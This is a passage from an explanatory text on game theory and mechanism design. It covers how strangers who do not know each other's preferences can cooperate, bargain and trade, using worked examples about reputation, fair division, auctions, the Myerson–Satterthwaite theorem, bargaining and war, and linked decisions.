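| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Compared with always defecting, tit for tat loses 1 point against a defector, in the first round, but gains 16 with a reciprocator. If *p* is the probability that Bo reciprocates, tit for tat is better when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1/17, or about 6%.

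That figure depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last. If each round counts *w* times as much as the one before, the threshold is (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1). When *w* is 0.6, Anna needs to believe that half of all partners reciprocate, and when it is 0.5, no amount of trust is enough.

The calculation also assumes that Bo is one of only two kinds of player, that nobody makes mistakes and that Anna and Bo agree on what counts as cooperating. When tastes are unknown, the low threshold can easily become high. If only one willing partner in ten would recognise her move as help, and the other nine behave like constant defectors, more than 10 in 17 strangers have to be willing.

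### Reputation among selfish players

When everyone knows which round is the last, even patient selfish players should defect throughout. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that slight uncertainty about the other player's type can stop this unravelling. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat. A selfish player who defects early reveals that they are not playing tit for tat, and both players defect from then on. A selfish player who cooperates leaves the other unsure and can go on collecting 3 a round. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit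 that does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time.

Suppose two rounds remain, Bo is a reciprocator with probability *r*, and a selfish Bo would cooperate now and defect in the last round. If Anna cooperates now and defects in the last round, she expects 3 + 5*r* + 1(1 − *r*). If she defects twice, she gets 5 + 1. Cooperating now is at least as good when *r* is 1/2 or more. Her belief can start much lower, because selfish players sometimes reveal themselves by defecting earlier. If she starts at 10% and selfish players cooperate in some earlier round only one time in nine, seeing Bo cooperate in that round raises her belief to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), which is 50%.

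This works only if the rare unselfish players would stop cooperating with someone who defects. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) points out that players who cooperate whatever happens give a selfish partner no reason to protect a reputation with them. The theory explains how cooperation can survive among selfish players but does not predict that it will, because the outcome also depends on which kind of unusual player people suspect. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, with a suitable choice of unusual type, the same method can support almost any pattern of play, including very unequal ones.

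Cooper and colleagues tested the reputation theory on students. Forty played 20 single games, with a new partner each time, and another 30 played two ten-round games, keeping the same partner within each game. Players cooperated in 22% of choices in the last ten single games, and in 52% and 57% in the two repeated ones. James Andreoni and John Miller had earlier read a similar difference as support for the theory. But the theory predicts that cooperation in a ten-round game will start at almost 70% and fall below 10% by the fifth round, and in the experiment it stayed above 50% until the ninth. Only 3 of the 30 pairs across the two games behaved throughout as the theory requires, and nearly a quarter of players cooperated in the final round, when a reputation could no longer help them.

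The single games differ because nobody could build a reputation in them. Cooper and colleagues classified five of the 40 players as altruists of some kind. Only one of the five cooperated in all of the last ten games, which suggests that whether the other four cooperated depended on what they expected of their partner.

### Altruism that nobody can see

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses such expectations in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player values the other's payoff at α times their own, and only they know their α. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the partner to cooperate can gain 2 by defecting, which reduces the partner's payoff by 3, and so cooperates only if α is at least 2/3. A player who expects the partner to defect loses 1 by cooperating but raises the partner's payoff by 4, and so cooperates if α is at least 1/4. If *q*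 is the probability that the partner cooperates, Hashidate's general formula gives a cutoff of (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*) for this game. The cutoff rises with *q* because defecting gains a player more, and harms the partner less, when the partner cooperates. If α is spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which about 54% of players cooperate.

In other games, players are more willing to cooperate when they expect the other player to do so. Hashidate gives an example with payoffs of 2 for exploiting the other player, 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −2 for being exploited. The required α is now 1/3 for someone who expects cooperation and 1 for someone who expects defection. If α is spread evenly between these two values, the same game has one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does. The equilibrium without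 cooperation looks unstable, however. If everyone expected 1% of players to cooperate, 1.5% would want to, and players who saw this would expect more cooperation the next time. Strangers who meet only once cannot adjust their expectations in this way.

Hashidate also argues that cooperation can collapse when players doubt their beliefs and lean towards the worst case. In a third example, with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, 64% of potential partners are altruistic enough to meet the middle cutoff, but a sufficiently doubtful player treats the share as below half. This argument is shaky because it uses a shortcut that, as Hashidate acknowledges, ignores how the partner's strategy responds. In this example temptation outweighs fear, as in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so by the main formula a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. Pessimism should do more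 harm in games like the second, where the main danger is being exploited.

In Hashidate's model, everyone knows what their partner would gain in each outcome, and the only unknown is how much the partner cares. Anna and Bo had the opposite problem with their parcels, since both had goodwill but neither knew what the other wanted.

### Punishing someone whose tastes are unknown

A much more general result, the folk theorem, covers games with no fixed end. It got its name because many theorists knew it before anyone published it. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can force on them even when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. By the theorem, if players are patient enough, nearly every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than this minimum can arise in some equilibrium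 (games with three or more players must also meet a technical condition). The players follow a plan, and if one departs from it, the others force that player down to the minimum for long enough to cancel the gain.

Mutual cooperation is one of many such plans. If Anna cooperated every time while Bo defected in one round out of four, she would average 2.25 and he would average 3.5, both still more than 1. The folk theorem does not determine which plan to follow, and the players may disagree about it (see "Disagreement about what counts as fair").

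To punish an offender, other agents have to know what it dislikes. In one of Joel Chandler Harris's tales, Brer Rabbit begs Brer Fox to do anything except throw him into the briar patch. The fox throws him in, and the rabbit, who grew up among briars, runs off unhurt.

An agent that does not know what the other side wants may be unable to punish it as severely. Suppose Anna controls the radio in a workshop that she shares with Bo, who gets 1 an hour from the music he likes and 0 from the music he dislikes. If she knew whether he liked jazz or folk, she could hold him to 0 by playing the other. Without knowing, she can only mix the two, and any mixture that holds a jazz lover to *x* gives a folk lover 1 − *x*. Alternating equally, for example, gives either type 1/2. Her threats can therefore support an arrangement only if the payoffs it promises the two types add up to at least 1. If she can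 also switch the radio off, and both types hate silence as much as the wrong music, she can hold either type to 0. Refusing to trade is often a sanction of this kind, because it requires knowing only that the other side wants to trade.

Several economists have extended the folk theorem to unknown payoffs. In 2005 Thomas Wiseman examined games in which nobody knows the payoffs at first, but everyone sees all the actions and any information that emerges. Patient players can experiment together until they know which game they are in, then get close to any result the folk theorem would allow in that game. Drew Fudenberg and Yuichi Yamamoto (2010) studied players who see only noisy public signals and don't know beforehand how the signals depend on their actions. They proved a folk theorem for cases where the signals are informative enough for players to distinguish the possible games statistically.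 Neither method would help Anna much if she could observe no sign of Bo's enjoyment.

Johannes Hörner and Stefano Lovo (2009) studied two players who may hold private information. They looked for equilibria in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever is true of the other. The players do not need a common prior, which makes the idea attractive for strangers. Punishment then has to work against every possible type at once, as in the radio example.

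Equilibria of this kind do not always exist. For example, two neighbours on a dark lane have one lamp between their houses. Its light is worth 1 an evening to each of them, but whoever tends it gives up a free evening. An ordinary neighbour values a free evening at 0.5, while a busy neighbour values it at 10. Neither knows which kind the other is.

1. A busy neighbour can secure 10 an evening by never tending the lamp, so they will agree to tend it at most one evening in ten.
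2. An ordinary neighbour can secure 1 by tending it every evening, so when the other is busy, the lamp has to burn at least ten evenings in eleven to make an agreement worthwhile.
3. An ordinary neighbour who behaves like a busy one, opposite another ordinary neighbour, therefore enjoys the light on nearly every evening and hardly ever tends the lamp, which is worth at least 1.36 an evening.
4. When both are ordinary, each must get at least 1.36 or they would do better to pose as busy. The most they can share is 2.5, which is the light for both and one free evening.

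Since 2 × 1.36 is more than 2.5, no single plan works for every type the other neighbour might be. Françoise Forges and Antoine Salomon (2015) studied public-goods games of this sort and showed that some have no equilibrium if players care only about long-run average payoffs. Equilibria exist when players discount the future slightly, and these share some features with the reputation models described earlier.

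### Starting small

People who distrust each other often begin by risking only a little. In papers published in 1999 and 2002, Joel Watson analysed partnerships in which the stakes rise over time and some partners would rather betray than cooperate. He found that trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation if they start small enough, however pessimistic they are at first.

If the stakes rise too quickly, a dishonest partner will wait to betray until there is more to gain. Suppose that betraying a cooperator yields 5 times the current stake and ends the relationship, that mutual cooperation yields 3 times the stake, and that Bo values gains in the next round only 0.3 times as much as gains in this one. If he betrays Anna now, he gets 5*s*, where *s* is the current stake. If he waits one round, he gets 3*s* + 0.3 × 5*s*′, where *s*′ is the next stake. Waiting is better only if *s*′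 is more than a third larger than *s*. As long as the stakes rise more slowly than that, he betrays her in the first round, when she loses least.

When agents move one after the other, it can also be easier for them to recognise a willing partner. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* finds, in a theoretical model, that sequential moves and communication both encourage cooperation in infinitely repeated games because they reduce the risk of being the only one to cooperate.

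Another way to win trust is to make a sacrifice that an untrustworthy agent would not make. Andrew Kydd developed this idea for relations between states in a 2000 paper and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, such as the large troop cuts announced in 1988, helped to win Western governments' trust because an expansionist Soviet leader would have been unlikely to make them.

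The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large such a sacrifice has to be. If Anna is patient, her total rises from 10 to 30 when she persuades a partner to play tit for tat instead of always defecting. An impatient exploiter gains only 4, by getting 5 instead of 1 in a single round. A sacrifice of more than 4 and less than 20 is therefore worth making only for a patient player. But Bo can interpret it correctly only if he knows roughly how much Anna gave up and how much an exploiter would gain from his trust. An expensive present from a wealthy stranger may be almost no sacrifice. Reassurance can therefore reduce uncertainty about intentions, but it relies on already knowing something about preferences.

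### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If Anna and Bo both follow it and Bo defects once by mistake, Anna defects in the next round, Bo defects in the round after, and they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Over a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the mistakes are. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both average 2.25 per round instead of 3.

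A more generous version sometimes ignores a defection. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund (1992) worked out how often a player can do this without inviting exploitation, and for these payoffs their formula gives one defection in three. However, a player who always defects then receives an unreturned favour every third round.

In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied how people deal with accidental moves. In their main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and the game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. People still cooperated a good deal when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players did not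 retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

Leniency is useful between strangers because it gives them time to discover a misunderstanding. It also helps when mistakes are random, because a player whose moves go wrong one time in eight gets most of them right. But a difference in tastes repeats the same mistake, and Anna's tea is wrong every week. Waiting for two bad parcels before he stops only raises Bo's loss from 1 to 2, unless one of them uses the extra week to try something else.

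### Hidden payoffs in the laboratory

In *Reciprocity, Trust, and Payoff Privacy in Extensive Form Bargaining* (1998), the economists Kevin McCabe, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith tested what happens when people cannot see each other's payoffs. Pairs of people took turns making decisions, and the experimenters varied the payoffs, how people were paired and what each person knew. When both could see all the payoffs, many cooperated, even if they played only once and could not punish a partner who let them down. The results strongly supported the predictions for purely selfish players only when payoffs were private.

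A simplified game suggests why. Anna can take a safe 40 for each of them or let Bo decide. Bo can then choose 50 each, or keep 60 and leave her 30. If he can see all the payoffs, he knows that she gave up a guaranteed 40 and took a risk that could benefit both. If he sees only his own, he knows that he is choosing between 50 and 60, but not that she has done him a favour or that his choice affects her. Another experiment, *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games*, varied who knew which payoffs in a trust game and found support for strong reciprocity, the idea that people will reward kindness at their own expense.

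Similar results hold when people move at the same time. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared how people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt when they could and couldn't see their partner's payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff. Players met a random partner from another group in each of 40 rounds. In both games, they reached the best joint outcome more often when they could see their partner's payoffs. When the payoffs were hidden, most players defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

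These findings seem to contradict the experiment by Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea described earlier, in which people cooperated more in the long run when they had less payoff information. Part of the explanation is that the better-informed players in that experiment also cooperated more during the first 30 rounds and fell behind only from about round 150, according to the literature review in the supplementary information to *Knowing me, knowing you*. The experiments also hid different information. Huck and his colleagues withheld what players themselves would have earned from other choices, which made it harder to calculate a profitable defection, while McCabe, Rassenti and Smith made favours harder to recognise by hiding the partner's payoffs.

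The same review describes a meta-analysis by Lenka Fiala and Sigrid Suetens (2017) of public-goods and collusion games. Information about what others earned tended to reduce cooperation, while information about what they chose generally increased it. People who see earnings may notice that those who contribute least earn most, and copy them. Knowing a partner's preferences therefore seems more useful when it helps people interpret actions than when it mainly shows them who is doing better.

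Cooperation can also survive when preferences stay private and change from round to round. In the experiments in *Which way to cooperate*, two players repeatedly decided whether to enter, and each had a private value for doing so. Cooperative pairs took turns when the values were similar, but settled on entering only for a high value when the values varied widely. Turn-taking is easy to check. Under the other rule, a player cannot tell whether a partner's value was really high in a given round, but will notice if the partner acts as if it were high far too often.

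Artificial agents have trouble cooperating when they do not know how far their interests agree. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of learning programs on a public-goods game in which each had 4 coins to contribute or keep. The common pot was multiplied by a factor that varied from game to game, and each program saw only a distorted version of that factor. With a factor of 3.5, contributing is best for both the contributor and the group. With 1.5, it helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off, and with 0.5, both players do better by keeping their coins. Uncertainty about the factor made the programs cooperate much less, even in games where contributing was best for everyone.

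A reputation system reduced the damage by rewarding programs for cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the rest ("Institutions among people who differ" covers how reputations spread through a community). An extra reward based on how well a program would do against a copy of itself also reduced the damage. However, the reputation system used the true factor, which the players did not know, to suspend its judgements in games where cooperation helped nobody. Anyone running such a system among real strangers would therefore need information that the strangers lacked.

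## Procedures that work without knowing preferences, and what they cost

A reciprocator has to infer what its partner wants from the partner's reactions. Some procedures make this unnecessary. In silent trade, each side only had to compare the other's pile of goods with its own. Other rules also let people consult only their own preferences. The protection this gives comes with losses, which economists have calculated exactly in some cases.

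### Cut-and-choose

Anna and Bo want to share a cake that is half chocolate and half strawberry. Anna cuts it into two pieces and Bo takes whichever he likes. If Anna makes the pieces equally valuable to herself, she gets half of what the whole cake is worth to her whichever piece Bo takes, even if he chooses at random or out of spite. Bo gets at least half by his own measure, because the two pieces add up to the whole cake and he can take the better one. Neither guarantee depends on what the other person likes, but someone has to stop Bo from taking both pieces (see "Institutions among people who differ").

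Suppose the two flavours are worth the following to them.

| | All the chocolate | All the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 60 | 40 |
| **Bo** | 20 | 80 |

If Anna knows nothing about Bo, she might put five sixths of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Each piece is worth 50 to her. Bo values the piece with the strawberry at 83, so he takes it.

If Anna knows Bo's tastes, she can put all the chocolate and slightly less than three eighths of the strawberry in one piece. This piece is worth almost 75 to her but just under 50 to Bo, so he takes the other one. Cutting is therefore better than choosing when the cutter knows the chooser's tastes, but worse when neither knows the other's. If Anna is only guessing and Bo turns out to love chocolate, he takes the piece she wanted and leaves her with 25.

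The guarantee also allows waste. Anna could have cut across both flavours, so that each piece contained half of the chocolate and half of the strawberry. Each of them would then get 50, although they would have got 60 and 80 if she had taken the chocolate and he had taken the strawberry.

*Price & Choose* (2022) analyses a procedure for two people who must choose between options they cannot divide. One player sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and the other picks an option and pays the first player its price. Suppose Anna and Bo need a shared office. The harbour is worth 10 to her and 5 to him, and the market is worth 4 to her and 15 to him. Anna can charge 3 for the market and −3 for the harbour, so she would pay Bo 3 if he picked the harbour. She ends up with 7 either way. Bo gets 12 from the market and 8 from the harbour, so he picks the market, which also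 has the higher total value.

The paper's main analysis assumes that the players know each other's preferences. In that case, Anna can raise the price to just under 5 and get almost 9. If she only suspects that Bo likes the market and charges 6, he picks the harbour, she gets 4, and together they get 4 less than they would from the better office. Anna could get 7 without knowing Bo's preferences, but she is tempted to ask for more when she has even a vague idea of them.

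### More than two people

With three or more people, everyone can get a fair share by their own measure and still envy someone else. In one simple procedure, a referee moves a knife slowly across the cake. The first of the *n* people to think the piece on the left is worth 1/*n* of the cake calls out and takes it. The others think this piece is worth at most 1/*n*, so they think enough remains for them, and they continue in the same way. But if Anna is the first of three to take a piece, worth 1/3 to her, the others may divide the rest into pieces she values at 1/2 and 1/6, and she would envy whoever gets the larger one.

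Ensuring that nobody prefers another person's piece is much harder. For three people, mathematicians have known a procedure with at most five cuts since about 1960. In 2016 the computer scientists Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published the first procedure that works for any number of people, *n*, and has a fixed limit on its number of steps. The upper limit they proved is a tower of exponents in which *n* appears six times. Even for three people, this number has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The best known lower limit grows roughly as *n*², so nobody knows how many steps such a division requires.

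### Prices that nobody can influence

Suppose Anna owns a boat that Bo might want to buy. An outsider posts a price, and the sale goes ahead if both accept. Each should accept exactly when the price suits them, because neither can change it by pretending. This is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. According to *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021), Hagerty and Rogerson proved that if a rule for trade between a buyer and a seller makes honesty a dominant strategy for both, and no money enters or leaves the deal, the rule is essentially a posted price.

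Dominant strategies suit strangers because they work whatever people believe about one another. Bergemann and Morris also wanted to rely less on assumptions about beliefs in their work on robust mechanisms, which responded to a criticism by the economist Robert Wilson. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports a related result by Chung and Ely about a seller who knows how buyers' valuations are distributed but not what the buyers think of each other. If the seller judges each mechanism by its revenue under the least favorable beliefs the buyers could have, then, under a regularity condition, no mechanism does better than the best one in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

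When there are several buyers, an auction can set the price. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna values a painting at 100 and the highest rival bid is 80. She pays 80 whether she bids 100 or 150. Bidding more than 100 changes the result only if a rival also bids more than 100, and if she wins then, she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding less than 100 can only make her lose a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her.

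The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to other joint decisions by charging each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) describes it as efficient for a general class of one-off problems in which people know their own values and those values add to or subtract from their money. Suppose three housemates are choosing a colour for the kitchen. Anna would pay 50 for blue rather than green, while Bo would pay 30 for green and Cem would pay 10. Blue wins by 50 to 40, and Anna pays the 40 that Bo and Cem lose. If Bo exaggerates and claims 45, green wins, but he has to pay 40 for something worth only 30 to him.

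Anna's 40 must not go to Bo and Cem, because Bo could then claim 39 and raise her payment to 49 without changing the colour. The housemates therefore have to give the money to someone whose claims do not affect the decision. A sale leaves a shortfall instead. For both sides to be honest, Bo should pay Anna's stated cost and Anna should receive Bo's stated value, so that neither can influence their own price. If the boat is worth 0.8 to him and 0.3 to her, he pays 0.3, she receives 0.8, and someone else has to provide the missing 0.5.

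These payments also use money to compare people's preferences, but how much someone will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they want something. A rich housemate can outbid a poor one who cares more about the kitchen.

### The cost of private values in a sale

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that without outside money, no procedure for selling one indivisible object has an equilibrium in which the seller and buyer trade exactly when the buyer values it more. The theorem assumes that each party knows only their own valuation, and that both are risk-neutral and may refuse to take part once they know it. It also assumes that the two valuations are independent and that each can take any value in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether a sale would be worthwhile.

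In the standard case, Bo's value for the boat, *v*, and Anna's cost of giving it up, *c*, are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever *v* exceeded *c*, the average gain across all cases, including the half in which there is nothing to gain, would be 1/6.

Bo will reveal his value only if lying wouldn't raise his expected profit. A buyer with a value of 0.80 can always act like one with a value of 0.79. He then gets the same deals, and every time he gets the boat it is worth 0.01 more to him. His expected profit therefore has to exceed the other buyer's by at least 0.01 times 0.79, the other buyer's chance of a sale. Adding up such steps from 0 to *v* gives a minimum expected profit of *v*²/2, or 0.32 for a buyer at 0.80. The average over all buyers is 1/6. By the same reasoning, Anna also needs 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade yields only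 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute at least another 1/6, as much as the trade itself is worth.

Without an outsider, they have to give up the trades with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that *v* must exceed *c* by an average of at least 1/2 among the sales that take place, compared with 1/3 among all worthwhile sales. The best possible rule allows a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

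| Rule | When they trade | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | *v* > *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 1/8 | 75% |

A simple procedure reaches the 84%. Anna and Bo each write down a price, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade halfway between the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which Anna asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and Bo offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, where *c* is her cost and *v* is his value. If her cost is 0.3 and his value is 0.7, she asks for 0.45, he offers 0.55 and they trade at 0.50. If his value is only 0.5, he offers about 0.42 and the sale fails, although it would have gained them 0.2 in total.

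### Ways around the theorem

Efficient trade is possible in some cases that do not meet the theorem's conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where a price of 2 produces a sale exactly when one is worthwhile. An earlier mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet is efficient without a subsidy if people cannot withdraw after learning their own values, but some may then expect to lose by taking part. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the value of the object adds to the value of money. They show that efficient trade is possible if people want more of the good as they become richer and their utility does not respond too strongly to their private information.

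*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the theorem does apply, the best rule still captures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions, and that no higher guarantee is possible. But that rule can be complicated, and finding it requires knowing both distributions.

A posted price needs less information. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, any fixed price between the two loses at most half of the possible gains from trade, because each side accepts it at least half the time. If the median cost is above the median value, even a price designed for the particular distributions of cost and value cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains, according to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026).

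Another simple method is to flip a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the standard case, Anna would ask for (1 + *c*)/2 or Bo would offer *v*/2, and either way they would capture 75% of the possible gains, the same as with a fixed price of 1/2. They don't need an outsider to set the price, but the person who makes the offer needs to know what the other is likely to accept. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* reports that this method guarantees about 32% of the possible gains across all distributions. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites cases in which it captures less than half.

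Not knowing preferences matters much less in a market with many traders. Suppose four people want to buy a boat, at values of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and four others each have one to sell, at costs of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Three pairs could trade profitably. The organiser cancels the least profitable trade, between the buyer at 5 and the seller at 4, and uses their bids as prices for the other two. The buyers at 9 and 7 pay 5, the sellers at 1 and 2 receive 4, and the organiser has 2 left over. None of these four traders could have improved their price by lying. The two remaining trades produce 13 of the 14 units of possible gain. With *k* profitable trades, the method captures at least 1 − 1/*k* of the gains, so ten such trades guarantee 90%, and nobody needs to know how values are distributed.

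### States that cannot simply ask

The same problem can lead states into wars that leave both worse off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that can either agree on how to split 100 dollars or fight over it. Fighting costs each state 20 dollars and gives each an equal chance of winning the full 100. It is therefore worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 30. Fearon argues that because wars destroy things of value, an explanation of a war must show why the two sides could not find such a split beforehand.

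One of his answers is that states do not know how willing their opponents are to fight. Suppose state A has to make a single demand and believes there is a 75% chance that war would cost state B 20 dollars and a 25% chance that it would cost only 5. If war would cost B only 5, B will refuse anything less than 45. A can demand 55 and be sure of peace. If A demands 70, it gets 70 three times in four and a war worth 30 to A the rest of the time, for an average of 60. A therefore demands 70 and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

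B cannot remove the risk by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would say the same if it were not ready. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon notes that the German chancellor did not want to look like the aggressor, so he also had reason to hide how firmly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

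As with reassurance, a costly step such as mobilising troops is more convincing than words. But such a threat often convinces only because it creates a real danger of war, so it can make war more likely even though it is meant to reduce that risk.

Hidden strength can have effects similar to those of hidden preferences. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders expected to defeat Japan easily and refused its offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, partly because his intelligence service knew Russia's weaknesses in the region. The Japanese could not just tell the Russians how good their army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe them.

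Private information alone cannot explain why a particular war breaks out. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining how an individual crisis ends to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, the same beliefs and the same demand lead to peace three times out of four. Fearon also regards the inability to make binding promises as a separate cause of war, which would remain even if all preferences were public.

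### Linking many decisions

People who deal with each other regularly can recover much of what they lose in a single decision. Suppose that every week Anna and Bo choose one of two films to watch together. Each is equally likely to prefer either film, and the preference is equally likely to be weak, worth 1, or strong, worth 2. When they disagree, they could toss a coin, which gives each an average of 0.75. Letting the one with the stronger preference choose, and tossing a coin only when the strengths are equal, would give each an average of 0.875. But if they asked each other how strongly they felt, both would always say "strongly".

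Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, solve this by limiting how often each person can claim a strong preference. Anna and Bo may each do so in only half of the weeks. If Bo uses all his claims, a strong claim raises Anna's chance of winning a disagreement from 25% to 75%. The extra 50 percentage points are worth 1 to her when she really cares and only 0.5 when she doesn't, so she does best to save her claims for the films she really cares about. To do this, she only has to compare how she feels this week with how she feels in other weeks, not with how Bo feels.

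Some lies remain. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) points out that an agent whose real preferences don't fit the quota exactly cannot report all of them truthfully. Over ten weeks, Anna will have to misreport about 1.2 times on average, or 12% of the time. Over a hundred weeks, she will have to misreport about 4% of the time.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the method works for many kinds of decision. As the number of linked problems grows, its results come arbitrarily close to those of any target rule that is efficient on average. An agent who is as truthful as the quota permits can secure close to its target payoff whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by conspiring. The method also overcomes the limits on a single sale. If a buyer and a seller bargain over many separate objects, and each must claim every possible valuation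 as often as it is expected to occur, the share of correct decisions approaches 100%. *A note on linked bargaining* gives a refined version in which the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of objects.

The method requires knowing how often each preference occurs. If Bo feels strongly in 80% of weeks but may say so in only 50%, he has to hide a strong preference in three weeks out of ten. If he feels strongly in only 10%, he can use his spare claims to win disagreements about films he hardly cares about, which leaves Anna worse off. The method also assumes that preferences in different weeks are independent. Friends may have some idea of how often each of them feels strongly, but strangers have to agree on a quota before they have learned this.

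### Storable votes

A committee can use a looser version of the same idea. Under economist Alessandra Casella's storable-votes system, each member receives extra votes to use over a series of yes-or-no decisions. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) calculated how well the system should work when members know only their own preferences. On their scale, deciding at random whenever members disagree scores 0%, and always satisfying the side that cares more in total scores 100%. The following figures are for two decisions and two extra votes per member.

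| Members | Ordinary majority vote | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 80.4–85.7%, depending on the equilibrium |
| 6 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

When two members disagree, ordinary voting always ends in a tie, so even a little information about how strongly each feels helps. With three members, there is always a majority, and it usually cares more in total than the minority, so storable votes can make outcomes slightly worse.

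Casella and her colleagues tested storable votes on students at two Californian universities. The students did not calculate the equilibrium strategies correctly, but nearly all of them used more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, and the overall results were very close to the predictions. In theory, two members also gain from any strategy that reliably uses more votes on stronger preferences, so they can benefit without knowing how each other's preferences are distributed. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, found that the system can give minorities more power without reducing overall efficiency.

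### Learning preferences by paying people

An outsider with enough time can also discover preferences by experiment. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator who knows the rules of a game but not what the players want. She offers payments for particular actions and sees how the players respond. If a bonus of 0.2 is just enough to make a player switch from one action to another, the old action was worth 0.2 more to that player. She then uses what she has learned to recommend actions and steer the players to the equilibrium she prefers.

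The players don't have to report anything, but they must learn from experience well enough that no fixed strategy would have done much better. The mediator's average payment per round approaches zero, but slowly. At the guaranteed rate, ignoring minor terms, halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The guarantee concerns the mediator's aims, which may differ from those of the players she is steering.

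### How people bargain over hidden values

People in laboratory experiments often bargain more successfully than selfish bargainers could in theory. In 2002 Kathleen Valley, Leigh Thompson, Robert Gibbons and Max Bazerman reported experiments with the game in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price. When the two could talk beforehand, they completed more of the worthwhile sales than is possible in any equilibrium of the game. Many pairs agreed on a single price, then wrote it down. These results don't contradict the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, because it concerns people who lie whenever it benefits them, and many participants told the truth or came close to it.

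Negotiators can also miss gains because they wrongly assume that their interests are opposed. In 1990 Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie asked people who were negotiating over several issues at once what they thought the other side wanted. Most began by expecting anything good for one side to be equally bad for the other, which psychologists call a fixed-pie belief. Those who discovered their mistake early in the negotiation earned more.

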